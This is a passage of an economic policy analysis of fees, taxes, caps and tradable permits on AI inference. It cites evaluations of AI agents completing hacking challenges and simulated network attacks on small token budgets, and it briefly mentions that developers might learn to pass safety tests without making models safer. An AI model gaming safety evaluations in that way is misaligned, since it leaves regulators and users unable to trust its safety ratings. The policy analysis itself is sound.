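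In Kang's model, the regulator judges each schedule by total private value minus total harm, assuming the worst pattern of selection consistent with what it knows. Most of the paper concerns goods that benefit others, such as vaccines, but Kang also proves the results for those that harm others.

If q is the amount a user consumes and m is the harm per unit done by users who consume that amount, harm per head is the average of m × q across all users. For a given average m, written μ, harm is greatest when the heaviest users do all of it. If 1% of users do all the harm, each does 100μ per unit. If each also consumes q̄, the largest amount anyone uses, harm per head is 1% × 100μ × q̄ = μq̄, the most it can be for that average.

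In the worst case, harm depends only on the largest amount of compute any one user uses, so restricting users below that amount takes away private value without reducing the harm. The best schedule therefore caps each user's compute and charges no fee below the cap. Raising the cap by one unit adds μ to worst-case harm per head and lets every user at the cap use one more unit. The cap is at the right level when the average value of that extra unit, counting zero for users who don't want it, equals μ.

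Knowing that selection is positive does not rule out the worst case, in which the heaviest users do all the harm. If selection is negative, however, the average of m × q cannot exceed μ times the average of q, so the worst case is that everyone is equally harmful. The regulator can then do no better than a uniform fee of μ, the ordinary textbook answer.

The reverse applies to vaccines. In the worst case, vaccinating the people who want it least brings the most benefit, so setting a minimum amount is best unless the keenest people are known to bring the most benefit, in which case the argument favours a subsidy.

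### Fee and ceiling in numbers

Suppose 90% of users are light users and 10% are heavy users. For someone using q million tokens a month, the marginal private value per million tokens is 10 − q dollars for a light user and 100 − q dollars for a heavy user. Without a rule, each light user uses 10 million tokens a month and each heavy user uses 100 million. The average harm, μ, is $5 per million tokens.

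Kang's best ceiling, q̄, satisfies 10% × (100 − q̄) = 5, so it is 50 million tokens. Under the alternative, a $5 fee, light users buy 5 million and heavy users buy 95 million. Either rule cuts average use from 19 million tokens to 14 million. The table shows private value minus harm per user.

| Who does the harm | No rule | $5 fee | Ceiling of 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only heavy users ($50 per million) | $45 | $57.50 | $170 |
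| All users equally ($5 per million) | $450 | $462.50 | $350 |
| Only light users ($5.56 per million) | $495 | $507.50 | $370 |

If selection is unknown, the ceiling guarantees $170, compared with $57.50 for the fee. If the regulator can rule out positive selection, the fee guarantees $462.50, compared with $350 for the ceiling.

This result depends heavily on the worst-case rule. The ceiling is $112.50 better than the fee when only heavy users do harm and $112.50 worse when all users do. A regulator that weighed just these two cases by their probabilities would choose the ceiling only if it thought the heavy-user case was more likely.

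The regulator can also benefit from knowing the most harm that any user can do. Kang shows that the best schedule for beneficial goods then has two subsidy rates, and the same reasoning in reverse gives two fee rates for harmful goods. If no user in the example could do more than $20 of harm per million tokens, the regulator should leave the first 6.7 million tokens free and charge $20 per million after that. This guarantees $340, compared with $327.50 for the flat $5 fee. The upper rate rises with the maximum possible harm until nobody pays it and the schedule becomes a ceiling.

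### Are the heaviest users the dangerous ones?

In some markets, heavy use is a warning sign. Kang gives the example of an American law that limits how much pseudoephedrine each person may buy in a month. Pseudoephedrine is a cold remedy that people can use to make methamphetamine. Someone with a cold needs little of it, so anyone who buys a very large amount is suspect.

A very large buyer of inference is more likely to be a software company than someone doing harm. Such companies can use billions of tokens on ordinary work, so a fee based on volume would probably fall mostly on harmless users. No public data match users' token counts to the damage they do, so this is a guess, though a reasonable one.

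The users who want inference most may not use the most of it. On the figures above, a ransomware group might pay up to $1,230 per million tokens for a run of 50 million and have no use for more. A software company might want 5 billion tokens but stop buying if the price reached a few dollars per million. Kang's model allows users to differ both in how much they value their first units and in how slowly that value falls as they use more. Selection is negative only if users who rank higher on either measure do not tend to be more harmful. If attackers rank high on the first and low on the second, selection is neither negative nor positive, and the theorem's fallback, a ceiling, applies.

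That ceiling guards against users who rank high on both counts, and they may not be the attackers. The theorem's fee equals the average harm, so it may be only a few dollars per million tokens, which is too little to deter any of the ransomware groups in the earlier table.

Attackers also have a reason to become heavy users, because they gain from larger budgets. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no technical skill needed from the user. But attackers do not always gain more than defenders. Kassianik and colleagues found that spending more than $0.80 per task added 18.8 percentage points to Claude Opus 4.8's score on hacking challenges and 2.6 to its score on investigating past attacks. GPT-5.5 gained 2.6 points on the hacking challenges and 6.9 on the investigations.

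A regulator could learn something about selection by comparing Kang's μ, which counts every user equally, with total damage divided by total tokens, which gives more weight to heavy users. If the second figure is higher, heavy users do more harm per token on average. Estimating either figure would require tracing attacks to individual accounts, at least for a sample. Setting a ceiling requires knowing both μ and how demand varies between users, while the theorem's fee depends only on μ.

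### Harm on a modest budget

Some attacks need far fewer tokens than any practical ceiling would allow. RAND gave Claude Code, a programming agent running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, a set of hacking challenges that people using 2025 chatbots had mostly failed to solve. It solved each one in under an hour, with prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking, and the whole set cost less than $20. At the price of AISI's Opus runs, $20 buys about 24 million tokens, well below the 100-million-token monthly cap used as an example earlier.

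In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.5 solved 91.5% of the hacking challenges at a cost of no more than $0.80 each. These exercises are easier than most real attacks, but a cap strict enough to prevent them would also prevent much ordinary programming. Testers already allow up to 16 million tokens for a single change to real software.

A longer attack can still fit under the cap. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, according to AISI. A user who was allowed one such attempt a month would have a 98.6% chance of succeeding at least once within a year, if the attempts were independent.

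In the worked example, attackers with modest budgets belong to the bottom row of the table, where only light users do harm. The ceiling is then worse than no rule, because it costs $125 of private value per user and prevents no harm. The fee looks better only because the example assumes harmful light users react to it as much as harmless ones do. If the harmful users ignored it, the fee would also be worse than no rule.

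A cap restricts large-scale attackers. Attacking 1,000 companies a month with 50 million tokens each takes 50 billion tokens, and a monthly cap of 100 million tokens per account would cover only two of them. Attacking all 1,000 would take 500 accounts, so the protection depends on how well the provider checks who opens them.

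## How would a tax on inference be designed, and what are the objections?

A government designing an inference tax has to decide what to tax, at what rate, and whom to bill. American politicians proposed several AI taxes in 2026, mostly to raise money or slow automation. A tax that suits those purposes may do little about dangerous uses.

### What to tax

The quantity or value that a tax applies to is its base. Five possible bases grow with inference.

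| Base | What it measures | Who pays the government | Tax per token if operations per token halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text that models read and write | Model provider | Unchanged |
| Operations (FLOP) | Arithmetic that chips perform | Model provider or data center | Halves |
| Revenue | What customers pay for AI | AI company | Halves if prices halve |
| Chips | Hardware that companies buy | Data center or chip importer | Halves, since each chip produces twice as many tokens |
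| Electricity | Power that data centers use | Data center | Halves |

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) compares what such taxes would cover. A tax on tokens misses the training of new models, and it gives large customers a reason to run their own models. A tax on purchases of computing time covers both training and inference, but a company can avoid it by building its own data center. The government could tax that internal use too, but only at a fixed amount per unit, because there is no sale price to take a percentage of. An electricity tax covers everything a data center runs, including cloud services unrelated to AI.

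A tax on chips would restrain AI use less than a tax on any other base, because the owner pays it once, however many tokens the chips then generate. Companies would buy fewer chips, but the tax would give them no reason to run those chips less.

If the unit is badly chosen, the tax can fail to track computation at all. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act puts a price on "computational processing" but, as the tax columnist Leahey (2026) pointed out, defines one unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data. One unit is about 2,500 tokens of English text, and a 10-megabyte video is 1,000 units, but neither figure measures how much computation a model did.

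The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), doubts that legislators writing a token tax can define exactly what a token is. Representative Greg Casar, who sponsored a token-tax bill, answers that AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers. That leaves open whether a tax office could check those counts.

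### When a model becomes twice as efficient

Suppose again that a million tokens cost $10 to supply and do $5 of expected harm. The government sets each of the five taxes so that it adds $5 to the price. Engineers then halve the operations needed to produce the same tokens. If chips and electricity are the only costs and competition is strong, the price before tax falls to $5.

The token tax still adds $5, so users pay $10, which equals the cost of supply plus the harm. The other four taxes now add only $2.50, so users pay $7.50. Under any of those four, someone who values the tokens at $9 will buy them, even though the cost of supply and the harm total $10.

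*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a conference paper in favour of token taxes, makes the same comparison with a model that writes code for a website. After the improvement, the same 1,000 tokens replace as much human work as before, but a FLOP tax on them raises half as much. The paper's own proposed tax has a similar weakness because it is a percentage of the customer's bill and falls whenever the price does.

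Efficiency can also improve in a way that favours a FLOP tax over a token tax. If a new model needs half as many tokens for the same job but twice as many operations per token, the FLOP tax on the job stays the same while the token tax halves. Token use can fall sharply, as the earlier mathematics example showed. If the job is a break-in, the harm per token rises as the number of tokens falls, so the government would have to set a new token tax rate for each generation of models.

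### The token-tax proposal and its audits

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on token sales to protect government budgets and living standards if AI replaces workers. At a 10% rate, an AI company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 of tokens a customer buys. The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers by AI companies above a revenue threshold. The country where the customer uses the tokens would collect it, so countries without AI companies of their own would also receive money.

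Companies could cheat by splitting the same text into fewer tokens, hiding the model's reasoning or misreporting which model they ran. The plan therefore has three stages of audit:

1. The cloud company that runs the model checks the reported token counts against its own records, without seeing inside the model.
2. If that fails, the government charges for the average number of tokens that a run of that type of model uses. Irwin and colleagues call this a norm tax and compare it to a method used in Norway.
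3. As a last resort, the AI company must show outside auditors how the model produced its output.

Irwin and colleagues rate the token tax as highly auditable, but they admit that nobody has solved the technical problems of the first two stages, so for now auditors would need the third. Companies that run open-weight models on their own machines would escape all three. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find them.

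Several features that make sense for raising revenue would make the tax less effective at limiting harm. A norm tax charges a 50-million-token attack the same as a short conversation with the same model. The exemption for business customers would leave most programming agents untaxed, and an attacker could register a company to qualify for it. A percentage rate also adds the least to the price of cheap models. At the prices of the hacking tests described earlier, a 10% tax would add $8.50 to a run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus and 12 cents to one with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model whose safeguards users can remove.

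### Who bears the cost

The company that sends the money to the government may recover it from customers through higher prices. Economists call the final division of the burden the tax's incidence. For a small tax, buyers bear a share of about

g/(g + e)

where e is the elasticity of demand and g is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1%.

If g is 2 and e is 1.1, buyers bear 65% of the tax, so a 10% tax raises the price they pay by 6.5% and reduces use by about 7%. If e is only 0.3, buyers bear 87%, but the same tax reduces use by less than 3%. When every chip is busy, g is close to zero, so providers bear nearly all of the tax, as in the earlier example.

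Critics often object that companies would pass an AI tax on to their customers. Faivre and Cen reply that this is partly how a corrective tax works, since higher prices reduce demand for the harmful activity. Flat subscriptions are an exception, because a subscriber who pays $25 a month instead of $20 still pays nothing for each additional token. The provider does pay for each token, so it has a reason to tighten its usage limits.

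### Setting the rate from marginal harm

In theory, the tax per token should equal the marginal harm at the best level of use. For ordinary cybercrime, a government could at least start from data on damage. Suppose investigators attribute $5 billion of damage a year to attacks that would have failed without AI, and total use that year is 1,000 trillion tokens. The average damage is then $5 per million tokens. The government would have to adjust this figure for how harm changes as use grows and for how harmful users respond to price.

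No such data exist for a catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose inference might cause a $10 trillion disaster, total use is again 1,000 trillion tokens a year, and every token adds equally to the risk.

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected harm per million tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 |
| 1 in 1 million | $0.01 |

The lowest figure would hardly change anyone's behaviour, and the highest would end most ordinary use. The size of the disaster is just as uncertain as its probability. If it killed all eight billion people and the government valued each life at $5 million, the damage would be $40 quadrillion and every figure in the table would be 4,000 times as high.

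Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of such events "inherently speculative". For the risks of very large models, they suggest a tax on unusually high profits. That would take money from the companies that gain most, but it would not make dangerous uses more expensive than safe ones. They also consider lower rates for models that do well on safety tests, which would reward developers for building safeguards. If safeguards cut expected harm from $5 to $1 per million tokens, for instance, the rate could fall to $1. Faivre and Cen warn that companies might learn to pass the tests without making their models much safer.

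Choosing the right cap requires the same estimate of harm as choosing the right tax, but a cap may be easier to pass because legislators can defend it without putting a dollar figure on a catastrophe.

### The 2026 debate

Interest in taxing AI grew quickly in the spring of 2026. PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026) quotes the economist Anton Korinek as saying a compute tax had become much more mainstream within three months. Supporters include the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, who wants the money to go directly to ordinary people, and the economist Simon Johnson, who considers the tax a sensible way to slow automation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a token tax, according to Bloomberg Government, and Bill Gates has called for taxes on tokens and robots.

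*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) surveys the plans in Congress. The table combines these plans with other proposals.

| Sponsor | What the plan would tax | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Representatives Casar, Foushee and Jacobs | Value of tokens or AI revenue | Create public jobs and slow job losses |
| Senator Sanders | Half of the stock of large AI companies, once | Share AI's wealth with the public |
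| Senator Kelly | Contributions from leading AI companies | Help workers and pay for energy costs |
| Senator Wyden | Data centers | Help affected communities and workers |
| Senator Warren | AI companies, partly by energy use | Invest in workers |
| Tom Steyer, candidate for governor of California | Data that large AI companies process | Build a public investment fund |

The Casar bill comes closest to a tax on inference. Casar introduced it in the House on 6 August, according to its official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is higher. These rates would apply while unemployment is 5% or less and would rise with unemployment above that level. The money would fund a new agency that creates jobs in areas such as housing and child care. The bill will lapse unless Congress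 passes it before the session ends in January 2027.

A 2% tax would add 20 cents to a $10 hacking run, whereas the fee considered earlier to deter attackers would have added $10,000. The tax would also rise when more people lose their jobs, not when a new model makes attacks easier. Under the bill described in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), a company that deploys an open-weight model pays only if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs, so someone who ran such a model to attack hospitals would owe nothing.

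None of the plans in the table is mainly meant to limit dangerous capability. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists several reasons to tax AI besides raising revenue, such as making data centers pay for the costs they impose on their neighbours, discouraging layoffs and checking the power of large companies. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group, does include pricing AI's specific harms, but as one of three broad uses of Congress's taxing power.

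Ramzanali cites an October poll in which 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. But the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, has written a model law, *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, against discriminatory taxes on AI.

### Lost productivity

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that a tax would slow the spread of a technology the economy badly needs. American productivity often grew by more than 3% a year in the 1960s, but official projections put growth at 1.4% a year for 2025 to 2035. Higher costs would discourage small companies most and would also affect useful work such as drug development and fraud detection.

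A corrective tax at the right rate stops only uses that are worth less than the harm they do. A low rate also causes little loss. By the earlier formula, a 2% tax with an elasticity of 1.1 costs users and providers about 0.02% of spending. This reply is much weaker for a tax high enough to deter serious attackers, because most of the use such a tax prevented would be harmless.

The economist Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, goes further and suggests that the best tax rate might be negative. Each purchase of computing power may help the industry learn to make it more cheaply, and new uses may inspire inventions elsewhere. If a million tokens caused $5 of harm to some people and $6 of benefit to others who hadn't paid for it, the best policy would be a $1 subsidy. Albrecht is not confident that these benefits are large, since chip makers may capture most of the gains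 from learning. A government that expected such benefits could also subsidize research directly and still charge for harm.

### Competitiveness

ITIF also warns that a tax would send investment abroad without slowing AI worldwide. Companies are already looking at Brazil and Mexico for data centers. Irwin and colleagues address this by proposing to tax tokens where customers use them, as most countries do with value-added tax. An American customer would then pay the same tax whether the chips were in Texas or Brazil.

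Taxing foreign providers can cause trade disputes. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies, so Irwin and colleagues recommend that groups of countries act together.

The reply is also less useful against dangerous uses than for raising revenue. An attacker in a country without the tax could use an American model against American hospitals without paying the tax. A tax on everything American providers sell, including exports, would apply to that attacker, but it would also give every foreign customer a reason to choose a non-American model.

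### Taxing an input

Albrecht's central objection comes from a result by the economists Diamond and Mirrlees that a government raising revenue should tax what people finally consume, not the goods businesses use in production. Taxing an input makes companies produce less efficiently, which leaves less for everyone to share. Computing power is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting and much else. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, likewise expect the cost of a token tax to spread through the economy.

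*Future tax policy*, by Korinek and Lee Lockwood, distinguishes AI services that consumers buy from investments that businesses make to produce other things. Taxing only the consumer services is consistent with Diamond and Mirrlees's result, and Irwin and colleagues adopt this design. Albrecht responds that such a tax is simply a sales tax on AI services. It would also exempt the business agents that use very large numbers of tokens.

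The advice against taxing inputs is about raising revenue, so it doesn't rule out a tax meant to reduce the harm an input does to other people. Coal is an input for factories, for example, but a tax equal to the damage from its smoke makes the economy more efficient. Albrecht accepts the general principle that a corrective tax should equal the external damage, so the disagreement is over how much damage inference does.

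### Revenue against deterrence

Gordon and Patel point out that a tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves little to tax, while one that raises a lot of money can do little to slow AI down. In the market from the earlier examples, a fee of t dollars leaves 100 − t units in use and raises t × (100 − t) dollars. Revenue is highest at a fee of $50, regardless of how much harm AI use causes.

| Marginal harm | Fee that corrects the harm | Revenue at that fee | Net benefit at that fee | Net benefit at $50 |
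|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 + 0.25Q | $36 | $2,304 | $2,560 | $2,437.50 |
| 20 + 4Q | $84 | $1,344 | $640 | −$2,250 |

A government that wanted as much revenue as possible would tax slightly too heavily under the gentle harm curve and far too lightly under the steep one. In the steep case, the public would be worse off than if nobody used inference at all.

The conflict disappears if the government sets the rate based on harm alone and treats the revenue as a by-product, because falling receipts are then no reason to change the tax. This is harder if the law commits the money to a jobs program, as the Casar bill does, because the people who depend on the program would be worse off if the tax reduced use. Gordon and Patel would raise the money by taxing income from capital more effectively. An inference tax would then only need to address harm.

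### Could expensive compute make developers less careful?

A tax on chips or operations would also raise the cost of building new models, which could change how much developers spend on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines this with a model of a race between developers. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance relative to rivals raises a developer's chance of winning, and a disaster harms everyone.

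If a developer uses an amount X of compute for performance and Y for safety, its performance p and safety s are

p = B × X^β

s = A × Y^α × p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of safety. A and B are constants, α and β describe how well safety and performance respond to compute, and θ describes how much harder it is to make a system safe as it becomes more capable.

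When the developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose there are two developers, each with a 90% chance of safety (odds of 9 to 1), and a higher price leads each to use half as much compute for both purposes. This multiplies each developer's odds of safety by (1/2)^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, the odds rise by 19%, to about 10.7 to 1, because the less capable system is so much easier to make safe. The chance that neither developer causes a disaster then rises from 81% to 84%. With θ at 0.5, the odds fall by 16%, to about 7.6 to 1, because the cut in safety work matters more, and the chance that neither causes a disaster falls to 78%.

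Prices that differ between developers have less obvious effects. A very large subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy, however, can increase the danger. If θ is high, helping the less productive developer is worse for safety than helping the more productive one, because it makes the race closer. This is a reason to be cautious about exempting smaller AI companies from a tax, as several proposals do.

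Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for a finite set of cases, so their results are robust patterns rather than proofs. Computing power is the only input in the model, so developers cannot hire more safety researchers instead of buying more computing power. The model also assumes that no developer enters or leaves the race, although in practice a heavy tax might drive some out. The paper does not estimate θ for real systems, and without knowing θ, a government could not tell whether a tax on development would help.

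The model also leaves out customers, who matter most for a tax on inference. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats serving customers as a third use of a lab's compute, which competes with safety research and work on more advanced models. If a tax on tokens made customers less profitable, a lab could move the idle chips to safety research, but it could also use them to build its next model sooner. A tax on all operations would remove the incentive to shift chips to the next model, but it would also make safety research more expensive.

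## How would caps, licences and tradable quotas be designed?

The designers of a cap must settle questions that a tax leaves to the market, above all who gets the permitted use. Most published proposals answer only some of these questions, and few are meant to prevent dangerous use.

### What counts towards the limit

As with a tax, the effect of a cap as models improve depends on the unit it limits. If engineers halve the operations per token, a cap on operations or electricity allows twice as many tokens. A cap on tokens allows more work when a new model needs fewer tokens for the same job.

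The rule must also specify whose inference counts. AI companies run models for their own researchers as well as for customers, and a cap on sales would miss the researchers' use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) covers both in a plan to limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Companies would log all their work in GPU-hours (hours on an AI chip), convert these to hours on one standard chip, and label each job as research, monitoring, inference for customers or inference for internal use.

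Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer a definition that counts too much to one that counts too little, because companies would have a reason to relabel their work. They also treat jobs that need little computing power as negligible. That is reasonable for a limit on a company's total computing power but not for a cap per task, because a break-in that takes 30 million tokens uses a tiny share of a large company's total.

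### A speed limit for AI systems

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes hard limits on inference to help prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The chapter *How to not build AGI* gives starting limits of 10²⁷ FLOP in total for any AI output and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for the rate at which a system produces outputs. Countries that host AI systems would write both limits into law and could adjust them later. The United States and China would also need an international agreement with strong verification, so that neither had to trust the other.

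The limit per output includes the computation used to train the model and to produce any earlier AI outputs that fed into this one. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* traces this chain back to the last point where a person significantly changed the input. This would partly solve the problem of defining what counts as one task for an agent. If each of 300 calls builds on the one before, the total for the last output includes the computation for all 300. Twenty independent attempts would presumably count as 20 outputs, unless a program compared them and chose the best.

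Both limits are far too high to affect a hacking run. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) estimate that a model with half a trillion parameters uses about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an exchange of 750 tokens, or roughly 10¹² per token. At that rate, the speed limit allows 100 million tokens per second, so a 50-million-token attack could run in half a second. The limit per output, 10²⁷ FLOP, is about what OpenAI would need to answer 2.5 billion prompts a day for a year on the same estimate. It would mainly restrict training, because a model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP could not lawfully produce any output.

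A government could write the same kind of rule with much lower numbers. Under a limit of 1,000 tokens per second, an attack that needs 30 million tokens would take more than eight hours, which gives defenders time to notice it. A programmer's agent that needs 5 million tokens would take almost an hour and a half. An attacker could still save time by running several agents at once, unless the limit applied to each user's agents combined.

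Aguirre concedes that better algorithms may require lower limits or make computation a poor guide to risk. As hardware gets faster, the rules would also apply to smaller clusters of chips, and eventually to single chips.

### How high to set the limit

A regulator can start from test results when setting a cap per task. Suppose 30 million tokens is the smallest budget with which any model has completed a certain attack. The regulator might set the cap at half of that, 15 million, because attackers may use tokens more efficiently than testers do. If a new model then completes the attack with 10 million tokens, the regulator would lower the cap to 5 million.

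The cap therefore gets stricter as models improve, even though better models give honest users more uses for a large budget. A cap of 5 million would block some ordinary programming, so the regulator would have to license larger budgets for programmers.

A cap on total use depends on a forecast of demand, which can be badly wrong. The European Union opened its carbon market, a system of tradable permits for emissions, in 2005. Christoph recounts in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that regulators issued too many permits, prices crashed and critics declared the scheme dead. Regulators then tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have now fallen by about 47%. Cheaper renewable power and other climate policies also contributed to that fall.

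In the invented inference market, where people use 100 units without any rule, permits for 120 would be worthless and would change nothing.

A cap can also fall behind demand. If new applications raise the marginal private value from 100 − Q to 200 − Q, the best level of use under the gentle harm curve rises from 64 units to 144. Keeping the cap at 64 would then forgo $4,000 of the $12,960 net benefit available, or almost a third. Inference use has grown so fast that a fixed cap on tokens is more likely to become too tight than too loose.

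Regulators will need to change the cap often, and companies that have paid for permits to use a fixed amount will resist. Fisheries regulators in some countries avoid this problem by giving each holder a share of the year's total catch. A company with a 2% share of inference would receive 20 trillion tokens if the total were 1,000 trillion, and 10 trillion if the regulator halved it.

### Who receives the quotas

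Permits under an effective cap are valuable. In the invented market, 64 permits at $36 each are worth $2,304, as much as the equivalent fee would raise. The public receives that money if the government auctions the permits, but AI companies keep it if the government gives them away, because scarcity still raises the price customers pay.

Many carbon markets, including those of the EU, China, California and South Korea, nonetheless give permits away. Bornstein and Bedi explain that governments do this to keep companies from moving to countries with laxer rules. The simplest method, called grandfathering, gives each company a fixed fraction of its past use. If the fraction is 90%, a company that used 10 trillion tokens in the base year receives 9 trillion and a new company receives none.

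Auctioning permits lets new companies bid, but the largest companies can afford to pay more, and one might buy permits partly to keep a rival from getting them. A regulator could limit how many permits each bidder buys and reserve some for new companies.

Paperwork also favours incumbents. Bornstein and Bedi cite an estimate that companies spend up to $35,000 a year complying with the EU's AI Act, excluding certification. That cost would be negligible for OpenAI but significant for a company with three employees.

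Licences and quotas can also depend on safety. Aguirre proposes tiered licences, with requirements ranging from simple notification for weak systems to quantitative guarantees of safety and control for the most capable ones. Christoph would auction tradable permits and multiply the number a developer needs by a risk factor based on independent evaluations. These permits cover large training runs, but the method would also work for inference. A provider with permits for 10 trillion tokens could supply 20 trillion if its risk factor were 0.5, or 5 trillion if it were 2.

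At a permit price of $36, a provider saves $18 on every unit it sells if better safeguards lower its model's risk factor from 1 to 0.5. The permits then fix the expected harm instead of the number of tokens, provided the evaluators get the factors right. If they rate a model at half its true risk, its provider can do twice as much harm with the same permits. Christoph acknowledges that computing power is not the same as harm and that such permits would be only one part of AI regulation.

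### A cap-and-trade plan for inference

Bornstein and Bedi offer the most detailed permit proposal for inference. They want to reduce energy use and let academics and small companies earn money from efficient methods. Companies above a certain level of computation would receive free yearly allowances of electric power for running models for consumers. Training would be exempt because they fear that capping it would damage research.

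A company's allowance is

A = O × B × C

where O is the amount of computation the company does and B is a benchmark for how much power each operation should need. The regulator can set the "assistance factor" C at 1 for everyone, or lower it for a company that has broken the rules or acted as a monopolist.

If a company actually needs power E per operation, its allowance covers A/E operations. For a company with C = 1 that performs 100 units of computation, the allowance covers all 100 if its efficiency matches the benchmark. If it needs 20% less power per operation than the benchmark, the allowance covers 125, and the company can expand or sell the surplus. If it needs 25% more, the allowance covers only 80, so the company must buy allowances, cut its use or become more efficient.

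Since O follows a company's own use, the plan does not fix total inference. Bornstein and Bedi mention the EU's practice of averaging output over two years. With that average, using one more unit this year raises the allowance by half a unit in each of the next two years, so a company at the benchmark eventually gets back the allowance it used. The plan pushes companies to use less power per operation but hardly discourages them from running more operations. This may suit its climate aims if efficiency improves fast enough, but it would not stop dangerous use from growing.

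Bornstein and Bedi also prove that companies use less computation under their system than without it. In their model, a company chooses its amount of computation x to maximise

−x^(−r) − cx

The first term is the loss from poor performance, which shrinks as x grows at a speed that depends on r. The cost per operation is c. The company does best with x = (r/c)^(1/(r + 1)). If it can also buy and sell the right to perform an operation at a price p, the best choice becomes

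x = (r/(c + p))^(1/(r + 1))

which is always smaller. With r = 1 and p equal to c, use falls by 29%. Simulations show that a company can even be better off than before if its free allowance is large enough, because it sells what it does not need.

The size of the allowance does not appear in the second formula. The whole reduction comes from the price p, so a fee of p would have the same effect. The proof also takes that price as given, but in a real market it depends on how many allowances the regulator issues.

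Suppose all companies are identical, with r = 1 and c = 0.01, so each uses 10 units without a rule. Each receives allowances for 10 units. At an allowance price of 0.01, each wants to use about 7.1 units and sell the other 2.9, but nobody wants to buy. The price falls to zero and use returns to 10, so these allowances fail for the same reason as the EU's early carbon permits. To reduce use to 7.1 units per company, the regulator would have to issue only that many allowances.

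### When permits should not change hands

Trading moves permits to whoever will pay the most. This is an advantage if every token is equally dangerous, because total harm stays the same. But a successful ransomware group might be able to pay more than $1,000 per million tokens, so in an open market it could easily outbid ordinary users.

Even without criminals, a permit sale can do more harm than good. Suppose a hospital uses tokens to summarise records, with an expected harm of $1 per million tokens, and an unvetted buyer wants them for a hacking tool, with an expected harm of $50 per million. If the buyer values a million tokens $30 more than the hospital does, the sale makes the two of them $30 better off in total but raises the expected harm to other people by $49. The regulator could keep expected harm the same by requiring the buyer to give up permits for 50 million of the hospital's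 tokens for every million it uses. But to set this ratio, the regulator would have to estimate the harm from each kind of user.

*Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed quotas can do better than tradable ones even when the regulator bases the exchange ratio on the expected effects of each use. If the harms from two uses are independent of each other, either a fee or fixed quotas will always do better than tradable permits.

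For example, suppose that some companies search hospital software for weaknesses, others search power-grid software, and a separate team repairs each kind of software. If companies spend q units on one kind of search, its marginal private value is 100 − q dollars and its marginal harm is 20 + 4q dollars. The marginal harm rises with q because an overloaded team takes longer to repair weaknesses. Demand for each kind of search shifts up or down by $10, independently of the other. The best fixed quota is 16 units for each kind.

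If demand for hospital searches is high and demand for grid searches is low, trading moves 10 units from grid to hospital searches. Users gain $100, but the hospital team now faces the results of 26 units instead of 16, while the grid team faces only 6. Harm rises by $1,040 on the hospital side and falls by $640 on the grid side, so the trade leaves society $300 worse off. Half the time, demand is high for one type of search and low for the other, so the average loss is $150.

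The table compares this result with the gentle harm curve, 20 + 0.25q, where the fixed quotas are 64 units each.

| Marginal harm of each kind | Tradable permits compared with fixed quotas | Fee compared with fixed quotas |
|---|---|---|
| 20 + 0.25q | +$37.50 | +$75 |
| 20 + 4q | −$150 | −$300 |

Trading is better than fixed quotas under the gentle curve, but a fee is better still. If one team repaired both kinds of software, harm would depend only on the total, so trading would add no harm and gain $50 on average.

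A regulator could allow trading among users whose tokens carry similar risks and affect the same people, and forbid other trades. For example, vetted security firms might trade with one another but not sell to the public. Dividing the market this way would leave fewer buyers and sellers in each part, so a large firm could influence the price more easily.

### Saving permits for later

Bornstein and Bedi would let companies save unused allowances for future years. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* supports saving permits for pollutants that accumulate, such as carbon dioxide, but not for those whose damage depends on current emissions. Saving therefore fits Bornstein and Bedi's climate aims.

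Cyberattacks are closer to a flow, since the harm depends on how many arrive before defenders can respond. A user with a quota of 100 million tokens a month who saved ten months' worth could use a billion in the week after a serious weakness became public. Saved tokens can also become more dangerous over time. If a new model needs 10 million tokens for an attack that used to take 30 million, the same savings will be enough for three times as many attacks.

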